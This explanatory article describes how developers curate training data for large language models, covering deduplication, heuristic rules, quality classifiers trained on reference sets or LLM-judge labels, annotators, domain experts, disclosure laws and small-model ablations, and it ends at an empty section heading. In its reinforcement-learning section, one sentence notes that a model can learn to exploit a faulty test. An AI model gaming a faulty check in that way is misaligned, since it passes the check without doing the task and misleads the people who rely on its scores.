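# How training data for frontier language models is selected: quality classifiers, contracted annotators and domain experts

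## What data curation is and where selection happens in training

Data curation is the work of choosing, cleaning and weighting the text that a language model trains on. A large language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next token in a text. A token is the unit of text the model reads, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Current models train on more than ten trillion tokens. Much of that text comes from the public web, but a great deal of the web is copies, navigation menus, advertising and spam, so developers discard most of what they collect. Later in training, they also discard most of the text that their own models have written.

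Some companies and research groups publish how they curate their training data. One is Reflection AI, a US developer that released its first model, Beam, in November 2026. Beam is open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained network and run it. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers every stage of training and gives numbers for most of the steps.

### The stages of training

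Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The model learns to predict each next token in a very large collection of documents. Nobody has to label anything, because the right answer is already in the document. Beam's pretraining used 23.8 trillion tokens. English web pages made up 35% of them, code slightly more, scientific and technical text 24%, and web pages in other languages 5%. After pretraining, a model can continue almost any text, but it has had little training in answering questions or finishing tasks.

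Midtraining keeps the same objective but changes the text. Reflection used 950 billion tokens here, about 4% of the pretraining amount, and weighted them heavily towards programming and science. Models wrote much of this text by reworking existing sources into a form that is easier to learn from. For example, they turned a derivation in a research paper into a self-contained problem with the result held back. They also turned a forum thread with an accepted answer into a stand-alone question, which a model then answered without access to the accepted answer. For the first 850 billion tokens, Reflection mixed in 10% ordinary pretraining text so that Beam would not lose what it had already learned. Half of the last 100 billion came from long documents, such as books and whole code repositories, to train the model on long inputs.

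In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on demonstrations, each pairing a request with a complete response to imitate. At this stage, developers select demonstrations rather than web pages. People can write them, and Reflection included some handwritten ones on how Beam should describe itself, but models generated most of Beam's SFT data. For example, an earlier version of Beam attempted a pool of tasks, and Reflection kept the attempts that passed checks for correctness and quality.

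In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task several times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The developer therefore curates tasks, each with a way to score it, rather than responses to imitate. Reflection gathered several million tasks from open-source collections, vendors and its own generators, then cut the pool to nearly one million. The scoring had to be free of errors, since a model can learn to exploit a faulty test. The difficulty also had to suit the model, because Beam's training compared attempts at the same task, and the scores don't differ if the model always or never solves it. Beam produced over 100 million attempts from this pool in four weeks. SFT and RL together are called post-training.

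### Who or what does the selecting

After removing identical copies, Reflection still had 97 billion web documents, far too many for people to review. Developers therefore use a quality classifier, a small trained model that scores every document, and drop, keep or repeat each document based on its score. They use classifiers mainly in pretraining, and again when choosing source material for midtraining.

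Developers pay contracted annotators, usually through outside data vendors, to label data and compare model responses, mostly in post-training. Every two weeks, Reflection had annotators compare responses from the latest version of Beam with responses from other models on 200 to 300 prompts. Five people labelled each pair, rating nine attributes, such as correctness and tone, and stating which response they preferred. Reinforcement learning produces too many responses for people to rate, so Reflection used the labels to tune a reward model, which predicts which of two outputs people would prefer, and scored the responses with that model.

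Domain experts, such as physicians, lawyers and engineers, write difficult tasks, reference answers and rubrics (checklists for grading an answer) that take training in their field to get right. This material is used in both SFT and RL. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company worked with "experienced professionals" to create data that represents real-world knowledge work. Reflection bought tasks in several domains from vendors and found them good and difficult but expensive.

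Human judgement also shapes the selection of web text, but indirectly. Staff at Reflection wrote instructions for judging a document and hand-picked a small set of test documents. A large language model, called an LLM judge, applied the instructions to several hundred thousand documents, and a small classifier learned from its labels to score the rest. The staff cannot have read more than a tiny fraction of the corpus. If their instructions rate some kind of writing too low, the classifier will probably do the same across billions of pages.

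### Filters and how to measure them

Before they score anything, developers remove copies. Exact deduplication computes a hash of each document, a short fingerprint that identical texts share, and keeps one document per fingerprint. Fuzzy deduplication looks for near-copies, such as the same news story with a different footer. Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take far too long. A common method, MinHash, gets around this by treating each document as the set of its overlapping runs of tokens and reducing that set to a short signature. For two documents with sets A and B, the chance that any given entry of their signatures matches is

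|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of runs the two documents share, divided by the number that appear in either. Only documents with similar signatures go on to a direct comparison. At that point Reflection counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate the two texts, and if they were close enough it removed the lower-ranked one. It skipped this check for some very long or repetitive documents, and accepted that the process would delete some text by mistake.

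A heuristic filter is a hand-written rule, such as one that drops documents that are under a certain length, have an implausible average word length, or repeat too many lines. Such rules take very little compute to run, but they can be imprecise. Many developers use a standard set from an earlier web corpus, MassiveWeb. Reflection tested that set on the maths, code and science web pages in its final mixture and found that the rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens. Presumably pages full of formulas or code fail these rules because they were designed for prose.

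Precision and recall describe the mistakes a filter makes. For a filter that flags bad pages, precision is the share of flagged pages that are bad, and recall is the share of all bad pages that the filter flags. For example, Reflection converted Beam's PDFs to text with a model that reads page images, and on some pages the model got stuck repeating itself. A detector for these pages reached 89.5% precision and 92.0% recall, and wrongly flagged 0.06% of clean pages.

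If 5,500 of a million pages are bad, a rate roughly consistent with those figures, the detector catches about 5,060 of them and misses 440. It also flags about 600 good pages, or 0.06% of them. Because bad pages are so rare, these errors make up about one in ten flags.

Both numbers depend on where the developer sets the cut-off. For a classifier that outputs a score, the usual measure that doesn't depend on a cut-off is AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the classifier ranks a random good item above a random bad one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. On a small, deliberately difficult set of web documents, Reflection's own classifier scored 0.913, while FineWeb-Edu, a widely used open classifier, scored 0.517, hardly better than chance. However, Reflection chose the documents, and FineWeb-Edu's developers built it to find educational pages, a narrower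 target than good writing in general.

### From 245 billion pages to 9.7 trillion tokens

Reflection started with 245 billion raw web pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit's free archive of the web, and from other providers. Exact deduplication left 97 billion documents, about 40%. The same step removed a larger share of the English dataset described in *CuraWeb* (2026), which came from twelve years of Common Crawl. It left 41.4 billion of 184.9 billion documents, or 22.4%. Common Crawl collects many of the same pages year after year, which probably explains much of the loss.

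The next step at Reflection was to sort the documents by subject, so that each subject could have its own filters. From there on the company counted in tokens. These are its figures for web text, in trillions of tokens, leaving out the non-English pages, which went through a similar but separate process:

| Web text | After sorting | After fuzzy deduplication | After heuristic filters | After classifiers | Share left |
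|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 35% |
| Code | 2.42 | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 19% |
| Science and technology | 6.91 | 3.99 | 3.38 | 2.29 | 33% |
| General English | 100.82 | 46.96 | 14.87 | 6.69 | 7% |
| Total | 111.01 | 52.67 | 19.50 | 9.74 | 9% |

Exact deduplication removed more than half of the pages, and about one in eleven of the remaining tokens survived the later steps. Fuzzy deduplication removed 58 trillion tokens, more than the heuristic rules (33 trillion) and the classifiers (just under 10 trillion) combined. Deduplication therefore removed most of the discarded text before any filter had assessed its quality.

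The classifiers still removed half of what reached them, and general English lost the most over the whole process. Reflection used no classifier on maths pages, either because they were scarce or because they were clean enough after the rules had run.

Reflection used an LLM judge even to choose its heuristic rules. For each subject, the judge scored a sample of thousands of documents from 0 to 4. Reflection then searched through simple rules with one or two conditions and ranked them by how much they raised the average score relative to the share of text they removed. It looked at what the leading rules would delete before adopting one. A person could overrule the ranking, and sometimes the adopted rule was not the top-ranked one. The company repeated this process until further rules no longer justified the loss of text.

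Developers also use classifier scores to decide which pages a model sees more than once, so the count of deleted tokens understates the classifiers' effect. Beam's final mixture contained 5.5 trillion unique tokens of English web text, and the model trained on them about one and a half times on average, for a total of 8.3 trillion. With code repositories, PDFs and other languages, the mixture contained 13.7 trillion unique tokens, and repetition raised the total to 23.8 trillion for the full pretraining run.

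### What developers do not publish

Nobody outside the leading closed laboratories could compile that table for GPT-6 or Claude. The European Union's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives the amount of text as "More than 10 trillion tokens", the highest of the form's three options. OpenAI names one public dataset, Common Crawl, and mentions quality filtering and deduplication without giving figures for either.

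The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, collects and grades these summaries. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AIAL complained that most providers name Common Crawl without stating which version they used, and that none listed the specific websites they had crawled themselves. Its running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, plus another 46 models for which AIAL believes the law requires a summary but could not find one. GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Most of the Claude models listed get a C and a D+. Apertus, an open Swiss model, gets an A and an A+.

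A California disclosure law, AB 2013, has produced much the same result. The law firm Goodwin (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identified a specific dataset in their first filings. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* does list "human trainers and researchers" among its data sources.

Disclosure seems to have got worse before these rules took hold. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the most opaque subjects. Some of that fall could come from the new questions and new companies in the 2025 edition, but the scores of most companies included in both years also fell, and Meta's halved.

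Publishing a model's weights does not reveal how its training data was selected either. Wan and colleagues gave DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, an average score of only 30, and *Institutional Books* (2026) makes the same complaint about the Gemma, GLM and Kimi models. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for projects such as OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia, which release the training data and recipe along with the weights. Even then, outsiders have to trust that the recipe produced the model, because different hardware rounds numbers differently, so repeating the run gives a slightly different model. The paper's own model, Open-1B, solves this by fixing the order of every calculation, but it has only 1.6 billion parameters, compared with Beam's 501 billion.

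Reflection published Beam's token counts and filtering steps, but it describes the LLM judge used in many of those steps only as "internally configured".

Detailed evidence about data selection therefore comes mostly from open-weight developers and academic groups, often from experiments on models much smaller than the ones people use. Closed laboratories very likely use the same kinds of tools, since OpenAI's summary mentions filtering, deduplication, vendors and professionals. Outsiders cannot tell whether these laboratories keep a tenth of their web text or a fiftieth.

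## How a web-text quality classifier is built

Nearly all developers who publish their methods build a quality classifier in one of two ways. Some collect a reference set of text they consider good and train a small model to tell it apart from ordinary web pages. Others have a large language model grade a sample of web pages, then train a small model to predict the grades.

### Telling a reference set from the web

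Reference sets came first. OpenAI used a classifier of this kind for GPT-3 in 2020, and Meta used one for its first LLaMA model in 2023, with Wikipedia as the reference set. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *The Data-Quality Illusion*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Take equal numbers of documents from the reference set and from the web crawl.
2. Convert each document into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length.
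3. Fit a logistic regression to the vectors. This formula gives each number a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, here the probability that the document came from the reference set.
4. Score a sample of the crawl to find the cut-off. To keep the best tenth of the pages, use the score that 90% of the sample falls below.
5. Score the whole crawl and keep the pages above the cut-off.

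Each training document is labelled by its source, so nobody has to read and judge it. According to *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025), the developers of DCLM, a widely used open classifier from 2024, labelled ordinary web text as low quality to avoid the cost of human labelling. However, the web also contains good pages, and the classifier is trained on those as examples of bad text.

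The choice of reference set determines which text the classifier scores highly. Google took the same approach as Meta for its GLaM and PaLM models, using Wikipedia and books. *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper that introduced DCLM, used text that answers questions. Half of this reference set was OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and responses written largely by GPT-4. The other half came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The developers paired each question with the answer that had the most votes. A page that explains something clearly should therefore score well with DCLM, even if it does not resemble an encyclopaedia article.

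Filtering with a badly chosen reference set can be worse than not filtering. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) tested five reference sets, separately and combined, in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*. Language models trained on text chosen with the combined set did best on average. Models trained on text chosen with two of the individual sets did worse than models trained on unfiltered text. One of these sets was a collection of exam questions, whose German portion came mostly from the driving test. The other had fewer than 2,000 examples per language.

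Messmer and colleagues' combined set also included questions from MMLU, a standard knowledge test that they later used to evaluate their models. The language models never trained on those questions directly, but the classifier could have favoured web pages that contained them. To check for this, they deleted every document that shared a run of 13 words with a test. That removed 0.19% of the filtered English documents and 0.16% of the unfiltered ones, and the filtered text still produced the better model, so leaked questions probably explain little of the improvement.

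### Turning a page into numbers

Step 2 is where most of the computing cost arises, and developers mainly choose between two ways of doing it.

The cheap option is fastText, a text classifier that Facebook researchers released in 2016. It stores a vector for every word, and optionally for every short run of words, called an n-gram. To score a page, it averages the vectors of all the words and n-grams on the page and feeds the average to a linear classifier. With N items on the page, vectors v₁ to v_N, a weight vector w and a constant b, the score is

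s = σ( b + (w·v₁ + w·v₂ + … + w·v_N) / N )

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the vectors and the weights together.

Each word contributes a fixed amount, w·v, regardless of the words around it, and the page's score depends only on the average contribution. If the model uses only single words, shuffling the words on a page doesn't change the page's score. Including word pairs captures a little of the word order. In *DataComp-LM*, adding pairs raised two of three benchmark scores by about a point and lowered the third by slightly less than a point.

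Because fastText relies on individual words, it can also pick up on words unrelated to quality. The DCLM developers suspected that menus and footers left in the training pages would lead the classifier to score pages by their website instead of their content. They thought that training it on text from a tool that removes more of this material might help.

The option that needs more compute is an embedding model, a neural network that processes words in context and represents a passage as one vector. Messmer and colleagues used XLM-RoBERTa, which has 279 million parameters, covers 100 languages and produces a vector of 768 numbers for each document. They added a small neural network with one hidden layer to turn this vector into a score. They left XLM-RoBERTa unchanged, so they could compute the vectors once and reuse them for every classifier they tested.

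Computing the vectors for 20 languages took about 4,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Training a classifier then took minutes on an ordinary processor, and scoring five of the languages took about 60 processor hours. fastText skips the embedding step and processes the whole page. XLM-RoBERTa accepts only 512 tokens at a time, so Messmer and colleagues used only the beginning of each document.

In tests across five languages, models trained on text chosen with XLM-RoBERTa and the small network had an average rank of 4.35, compared with 7.17 for fastText and 8.72 for unfiltered text (lower is better). Messmer and colleagues still recommend fastText to groups that lack the compute to produce the embeddings.

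### What the score means

It is tempting to read a score of 0.9 as "90% good". What a reference-set classifier estimates is narrower. Let p_HQ(x) be how common documents like x are in the reference set, and p_LQ(x) how common they are in ordinary web text. (HQ and LQ stand for high and low quality.) A perfect classifier, trained on equal numbers from each, would output

s(x) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x))

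A page's score depends on how common its type is in the reference set relative to the web. Suppose one type makes up 4% of the reference set and 8% of the web. It scores 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.08), or 0.33. Another type makes up 1% of the reference set but only 0.1% of the web, so it scores 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001), or 0.91. A type that is equally common in both scores 0.5. A developer who keeps only pages that score above 0.5 would discard every page of the first type, even though that type is four times as common in the reference set as the second.

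This reduces the harm from mislabelling good pages. Training counts good explanations on the web as bad text, but they still score highly if such explanations are much rarer on the web than in the reference set. The classifier can underrate good text of a kind that the reference set leaves out. News articles, for instance, are common on the web but largely missing from DCLM's reference set, which may be why some of them score poorly.

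The ratio of web pages to reference documents in the training data also affects the scores, but not how pages rank. With ten web pages for every reference document, the two types in the example would score 0.05 and 0.50 instead of 0.33 and 0.91. Developers who keep a fixed share of the crawl would select the same pages in both cases, but a cut-off copied from somebody else's classifier could keep far too many pages or far too few.

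Real classifiers only approximate the formula, because they have limited training data and work from words or embeddings rather than page types. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the approximation by choosing harder web examples. A random web page is often an advert or a broken menu, which is easy to tell from an exam question. They trained a first classifier, scored the web with it and took pages between the 50th and 75th percentiles, which tended to be fluent but not very informative. They then trained a second classifier with those pages as its bad examples.

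This raised the resulting language models' average accuracy in French from 40.9% to 41.7%. Changing the random seed used to sample the classifier's training data changed French results by about as much, so the gain is weak evidence on its own. Spanish results improved by only 0.3 points.

### Learning from an LLM judge

Some kinds of quality are easier to describe than to collect examples of. To select pages with educational value, *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) used grades from a language model instead of a reference set. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model graded 460,000 random pages from one Common Crawl snapshot on a scale from 0 to 5. A small classifier built on embeddings then learned to predict the grade from the page. The classifier and the dataset it selected are both called FineWeb-Edu. According to the paper, Meta and Microsoft had already used the technique for Llama 3 and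 Phi-3, but the training data for those models is not public.

The criterion is now written in a prompt in ordinary language. To favor reasoning over facts, a developer can rewrite a few sentences and label a new sample, instead of collecting new documents as a reference-set classifier would require. Each label is also based on the page itself, so a good page on the open web can count as a good example.

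The judge could in principle grade every page itself, without the small model, but nobody does this at full scale because it would take too much compute. A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads, so a 70-billion-parameter judge would need around 2 × 10²⁴ operations to read FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. That is roughly 1.5 million chip hours on H100s running at 40% of their top speed, compared with 6,000 for the FineWeb-Edu classifier.

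Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and Beam uses 23.4 billion of its parameters for any one token. By that estimate, grading FineWeb with Llama would take about 60% as much compute as Beam's whole pretraining run. Grading the 111 trillion tokens that Reflection had after sorting its web pages by subject would take more than four times as much compute as that run, and a developer would do better to use that compute to train a bigger model.

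### How Reflection built Beam's classifier

Neither the DCLM classifier nor the FineWeb-Edu classifier did well on Reflection's hand-picked set of difficult web pages, so the company trained its own. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the steps.

Staff began with the judge, which gave each page a yes-or-no label instead of a grade from 0 to 5. They adjusted its prompt mainly on examples from outside the hand-picked set, to avoid fitting it too closely to that set. The finished judge agreed with the staff's labels on the hand-picked set with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is a good result, but agreement would probably be lower on borderline pages, because the staff had chosen pages whose quality they considered clear-cut.

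Next, Reflection chose which pages the judge would label. FineWeb-Edu had drawn its pages at random, which presumably yields a lot of obvious junk and few examples of unusual kinds of page. Reflection started from a sample of 522 million documents and tagged each with its format, its topic and a rough quality score from an older in-house classifier. It then picked several hundred thousand of them, around one in a thousand, by weighted reservoir sampling, which goes through a list once and keeps a fixed number of items, with higher-weighted items more likely to be kept.

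The company compared several sets of weights. The best one mostly preserved the natural mix of the web, but added more pages in rare formats and more pages that the older classifier had rated middling or good. A filter's decisions are hardest and matter most on these pages, so it makes sense to have the judge rate more of them.

Finally, Reflection trained two classifiers on the judge's labels: a small model of its own design and an ordinary fastText model. It compared them with the two open classifiers in three ways:

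| Test | DCLM (fastText) | FineWeb-Edu | Reflection's fastText | Reflection's own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels on natural web pages (AUC) | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Staff's labels on hand-picked pages (AUC) | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Ranking of about 100 pages (Spearman) | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.88 |

For the last row, another LLM judge ranked all the pages by comparing them in pairs. Spearman's correlation measures how closely a classifier's ranking matches the judge's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Reflection cared about the whole order because it planned to repeat the best pages more often than the merely decent ones.

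DCLM and Reflection's fastText model are the same type of classifier trained on different examples, so comparing them shows roughly how much the labels contributed. On natural web pages, new labels raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.85, and the more powerful model added another 0.10. On the hand-picked pages, the labels added only 0.10 and the model added 0.17. Reflection chose those pages to expose weaknesses such as rejecting a well-written document because its subject is taboo. A model that averages word scores would probably struggle with them, since taboo words lower a page's score however well the author uses them.

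Reflection's classifiers have some advantage in the first and last rows, which measure agreement with an LLM judge. Only they were trained on an LLM's judgments of general quality, while FineWeb-Edu was trained on judgments from a prompt about education. The hand-picked pages are the only test against human opinion, and there are few of them. Reflection also trained language models on the text each classifier preferred, and the classifiers ranked in the same order, which is stronger evidence.

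Reflection built the quality classifiers for code and science pages in the same general way. The classifiers that sort pages by subject needed an extra loop because, with 97 billion documents to sort, even a low false-positive rate would put many irrelevant pages in the maths collection. Staff looked for documents where the small model and a judge disagreed, added them to the training examples and retrained the model.

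### Combining several scores

A single quality score has to reflect both writing and content, but a page can be beautifully written and contain nothing worth learning, or be badly formatted and full of useful facts. *Meta-rater* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) therefore combined 25 scores for each document. Some were counts, such as the number of sentences, and others measured similarity to books, Wikipedia or mathematical text. Eleven came from classifiers, including FineWeb-Edu and four new ones for professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness. The researchers trained the new classifiers on 500,000 documents graded by a version of Llama.

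The hard part is choosing how much weight to give each score, which Zhuang and colleagues did by experiment. They drew 25 weights at random, selected the documents with the highest weighted total, trained a tiny language model on them and measured its loss, the error in its predictions, on separate text. After 256 rounds, they fitted a statistical model that predicts the loss from the weights, and used it to search many more combinations than it was practical to test by training.

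A 1.3-billion-parameter model averaged 47.01% on eight benchmarks when trained on text chosen with the resulting weights, compared with 43.78% when trained on randomly chosen text. Using only an existing rating of educational value achieved most of that gain, with an average of 46.16%. Giving all 25 scores equal weight produced only 44.65%, so adding more scores without tuning their weights can work less well than using one good score.

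Selecting by writing style alone gave 45.83%, two points better than random selection, but writing style received a weight of just 0.05% in the combination. Presumably the other scores already captured whatever was useful in it.

Finding the weights took less than 1% of the compute needed to train the 1.3-billion-parameter model, but running all the classifiers over the corpus to compute the scores took 1.4 times as much compute as training that model. Scoring took only 17% as much compute as training a 3.3-billion-parameter model on more text, and the scores can be reused. Still, a developer with a hundred trillion tokens of web text would have to consider whether running eleven neural networks over it is worth the compute.

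### Learning scores from results

The *Meta-rater* weights come from measured results, but people still had to decide that qualities such as readability and professionalism were worth scoring. A method called MATES goes further by basing the score itself on results, so nobody has to define quality. It estimates how much a model would improve on chosen test material after training on a document, then trains a small model to predict this effect for the rest of the corpus.

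When Zhuang and colleagues ran MATES on the same corpus, it averaged 43.79%, about the same as random selection. They tested only one model size and were promoting a competing method, so the result doesn't rule out the idea. It does suggest that the influence of a single web page is hard to estimate, which isn't surprising when a training run contains many millions of pages.

A crude shortcut is also possible, using a benchmark as the reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues did this with ARC-Easy, a collection of school science questions, and it led to the highest ARC-Easy scores of any reference set they compared. That might satisfy a developer who wants a model for school science, but it is little evidence of how well the model would do at anything else.

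### Judging groups of pages

In all of these methods, a small model has to generalise from the judge's sample to the rest of the web. *TBDFiltering* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) does not use one. It computes an embedding for each document, or for each piece of a long one, then groups similar texts into clusters and merges those into larger clusters to form a tree with six levels.

The filtering started at the top of the tree. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, graded up to 100 random texts from a cluster on a scale from 0 to 5. With the researchers' general-purpose prompt, the procedure kept the entire cluster if the average grade was 3 or more and discarded it if the average was 1 or less. Clusters in between counted as mixed, so the model then graded texts from the smaller clusters inside them. As a result, it graded more texts from the parts of the web where good and bad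 pages are close together. The method works only if similar texts tend to have similar quality, and the researchers found that grades became more uniform further down the tree.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues trained models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on the filtered text. Accuracy was 1–5% higher in relative terms than with unfiltered text, so a score of 50% would rise to between 50.5% and 52.5%. Compared with FineWeb-Edu, results were somewhat better for the two smaller sizes and about equal for the largest. They call this comparison inconclusive because Gemini and Llama are different judges, and better grades alone might explain the difference.

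The judge graded less than 10% of the texts, which saves work compared with grading all of them but can still leave many to grade. The paper's version of FineWeb has nearly 6 billion documents, so even 1% would be about 60 million gradings, more than a hundred times as many as FineWeb-Edu needed.

### Other languages

Developers have plenty of good English text to use as a reference set and judges that read English well, but they have less of both for most other languages.

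To build the FineWeb2-HQ dataset, Messmer and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of 20 languages, using up to 80,000 reference documents and an equal number of web pages. A model trained on text chosen this way needed as little as 15% of the tokens to match the MMLU score of a model trained on unfiltered text. The approach requires reference documents in every language, and these quickly become scarce; Danish already had too few for one version of the experiment.

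In April 2026, Turki and colleagues tested whether a quality classifier could work in a language it wasn't trained on. Multilingual embedding models place sentences with similar meanings close together whatever the language, so a classifier trained on embeddings of one language might carry over to another. They trained a classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and applied it to French web pages. Its ranking of the pages closely matched that of a classifier trained on French, with a Spearman correlation of 0.88. Language models trained on the Nordic classifier's selection averaged 41.5%, and those trained on the French classifier's selection averaged 40.9%, a difference within the variation between random seeds.

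Oddly, a classifier trained on Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Romanian and Catalan matched the French ranking less well, at 0.71. Turki and colleagues suggest that it learned grammatical patterns that don't quite fit French. A more mundane explanation is that it used a different, extended reference set, while the Nordic and French classifiers shared one. The researchers also acknowledge that the classifiers may partly be recognising formatting, such as the layout of a Wikipedia article or a question and answer, which looks much the same in any language.

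*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that doesn't need new reference documents. The researchers took a random 0.1% of web pages in the 100 largest languages after English, about 5 million documents, and had a language model translate them into English, which took about 750 H100 hours. The DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers then scored the translations. A small network learned to predict those scores from embeddings of the original pages, so once trained it can score pages without translating them. The researchers translated into English rather than out of it so that the network would train on text people had actually put online in each language.

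The largest experiment started with an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on 9.5 trillion tokens and trained it on another 63 billion from each selection. The adapted DCLM gave the best average score, 53.4%, against 52.9% for text selected without a quality classifier. The gap was small partly because the filtered text made up less than 1% of the model's training data. For 1-billion-parameter models trained from scratch, the adapted FineWeb-Edu reached 41.4%, against 38.5% without a classifier. Both results were close to those of Turki and colleagues' pooled classifier, which needs reference documents in many languages.

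The adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier was built in three steps. Llama graded English pages according to an English prompt, a small classifier learned the grades, and a multilingual network learned that classifier's scores on machine translations. The resulting network can rank pages in other languages, including Basque. Sabolčec and colleagues checked for cultural bias with questions about everyday life in different countries. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on text the network selected scored 61.6%, about the same as the 61.4% for one trained on text from the pooled classifier. When they trained the network on English pages alone, the score fell to 59.3%.

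## How developers decide how much text to keep

After a quality classifier ranks web pages, the developer decides how many of the top-ranked pages to keep and whether to train on the best ones more than once. Both choices depend on how much text is available and how long the training run will be, so developers make them by experiment.

### Testing a filter on small models

The basic experiment is an ablation, which here means comparing models that were trained identically except for their text. A full pretraining run for every candidate filter would cost too much, so developers train small models instead. A filter can help at one model size and do nothing at another, so Reflection tested each change to Beam's recipe on a "scaling ladder", a series of models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters (the ones a model uses for any one token). All models on a ladder were trained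 on the same number of tokens per active parameter. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, models with fewer than 500 million active parameters gave little useful signal.

For each run, Reflection measured the model's loss on text outside its training data. It then fitted a curve to the losses of the baseline models:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations. The constant c is the loss that the curve approaches as compute grows but never reaches. Because b is negative, the other term, aC^b, shrinks with more compute. To judge a new filter, Reflection trained a model on the filtered text, took its loss L, and used the curve to work out how much compute the baseline would have needed for the same loss. Dividing that by the compute actually used gives the compute efficiency:

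CE = (1/C) × ((L − c) / a)^(1/b)

In an invented example, the baseline has a = 0.4, b = −0.15 and c = 0.5, and one unit of compute is one test run. After one unit, the baseline has a loss of 0.9000, while a model trained on newly filtered text has a loss of 0.8824. Reaching 0.8824 on the old text would take 1.35 units, so the compute efficiency is 1.35.

A value of 1.35 therefore means that the baseline needs 35% more compute to reach the same loss, or that training on the new text takes about 74% as much compute as the baseline. It does not mean that the model scores 35% higher on anything. In the example, the loss fell by only 2%, but the compute saving is much larger because the curve is nearly flat.

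The flatness also makes the measure noisy, since a tiny random difference in loss turns into a noticeable difference in compute. Reflection ignored differences in compute efficiency of less than 5%. It adopted a change only if the gain held up across the ladder and the change didn't destabilise training or lower benchmark scores. From time to time it also trained the next-larger model with many changes combined, because changes that help separately may interfere with each other.

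### How much classifiers have helped

The early gains from classifiers were large, partly because they were measured against text filtered only with hand-written rules. Messmer and colleagues report that a model trained on 38 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu did about as well as one trained on 350 billion tokens without classifier filtering. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DCLM-Baseline, the dataset selected by the DCLM classifier, scored 64% on MMLU. That was 6.6 points more than MAP-Neo, an earlier open model, with 40% less compute, according to Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025) in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*. The two models also differed in other ways, so the classifier may not explain the whole gap.

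Mizrahi and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled estimate in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* by training over 500 models and fitting scaling curves for several filters. To reach the same accuracy as models trained with their own filter, models trained on DCLM-Baseline needed 2.1 times as much compute, and models trained on text filtered only by rules needed 4.7 times as much. The ratio of these figures suggests that DCLM's filter alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 2.2 compared with rules.

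The filter that Mizrahi and colleagues built prefers pages that resemble questions from ten benchmarks, and they measured the factor of 2.1 on those same benchmarks. A developer who cares about other abilities should therefore expect a smaller factor, even though the researchers used only the benchmarks' training questions and removed pages that overlapped with the test questions. When they targeted 39 other benchmarks instead, the filter matched or beat the existing filters on the original ten.

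Reflection's classifier had a compute efficiency of 1.35 compared with DCLM's. To isolate the classifier's effect, the company ranked the same English web pages with each classifier, applied the same repetition schedule to both rankings and trained a ladder of models on each result. The 1.35 is an average over the ladder, measured by loss on general web text. Only the English web data differed between the runs, so Reflection used loss on code and science text as a control, expecting it to stay the same. English web pages are only part of Beam's training text, so the result doesn't show that the better classifier cut the compute needed for the whole model by a quarter.

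*FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) compares entire pipelines rather than classifiers alone. The FLUX pipeline kept 50 billion tokens from one Common Crawl snapshot, while DCLM kept 40 billion. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on 60 billion tokens of FLUX text averaged 51.92% on nine benchmarks. Models of the same size trained on as many tokens averaged 50.48% with text from DCLM and 48.83% with text from FineWeb, which uses rules but no quality classifier. The FLUX model reached the DCLM model's final score with 34.4% less compute.

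FLUX keeps more text because it deletes bad lines from pages that other pipelines would discard entirely, and because it accepts a page if either of two classifiers scores it highly enough. One classifier is DCLM's, and the other favours pages similar to training questions from the nine benchmarks in the comparison, which gives FLUX an advantage on those benchmarks. Better cleaning probably also explains part of FLUX's lead, because without any classifier, models with 530 million parameters averaged 45.45% on FLUX text and 44.40% on DCLM text.

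### Strict cuts and repeated text

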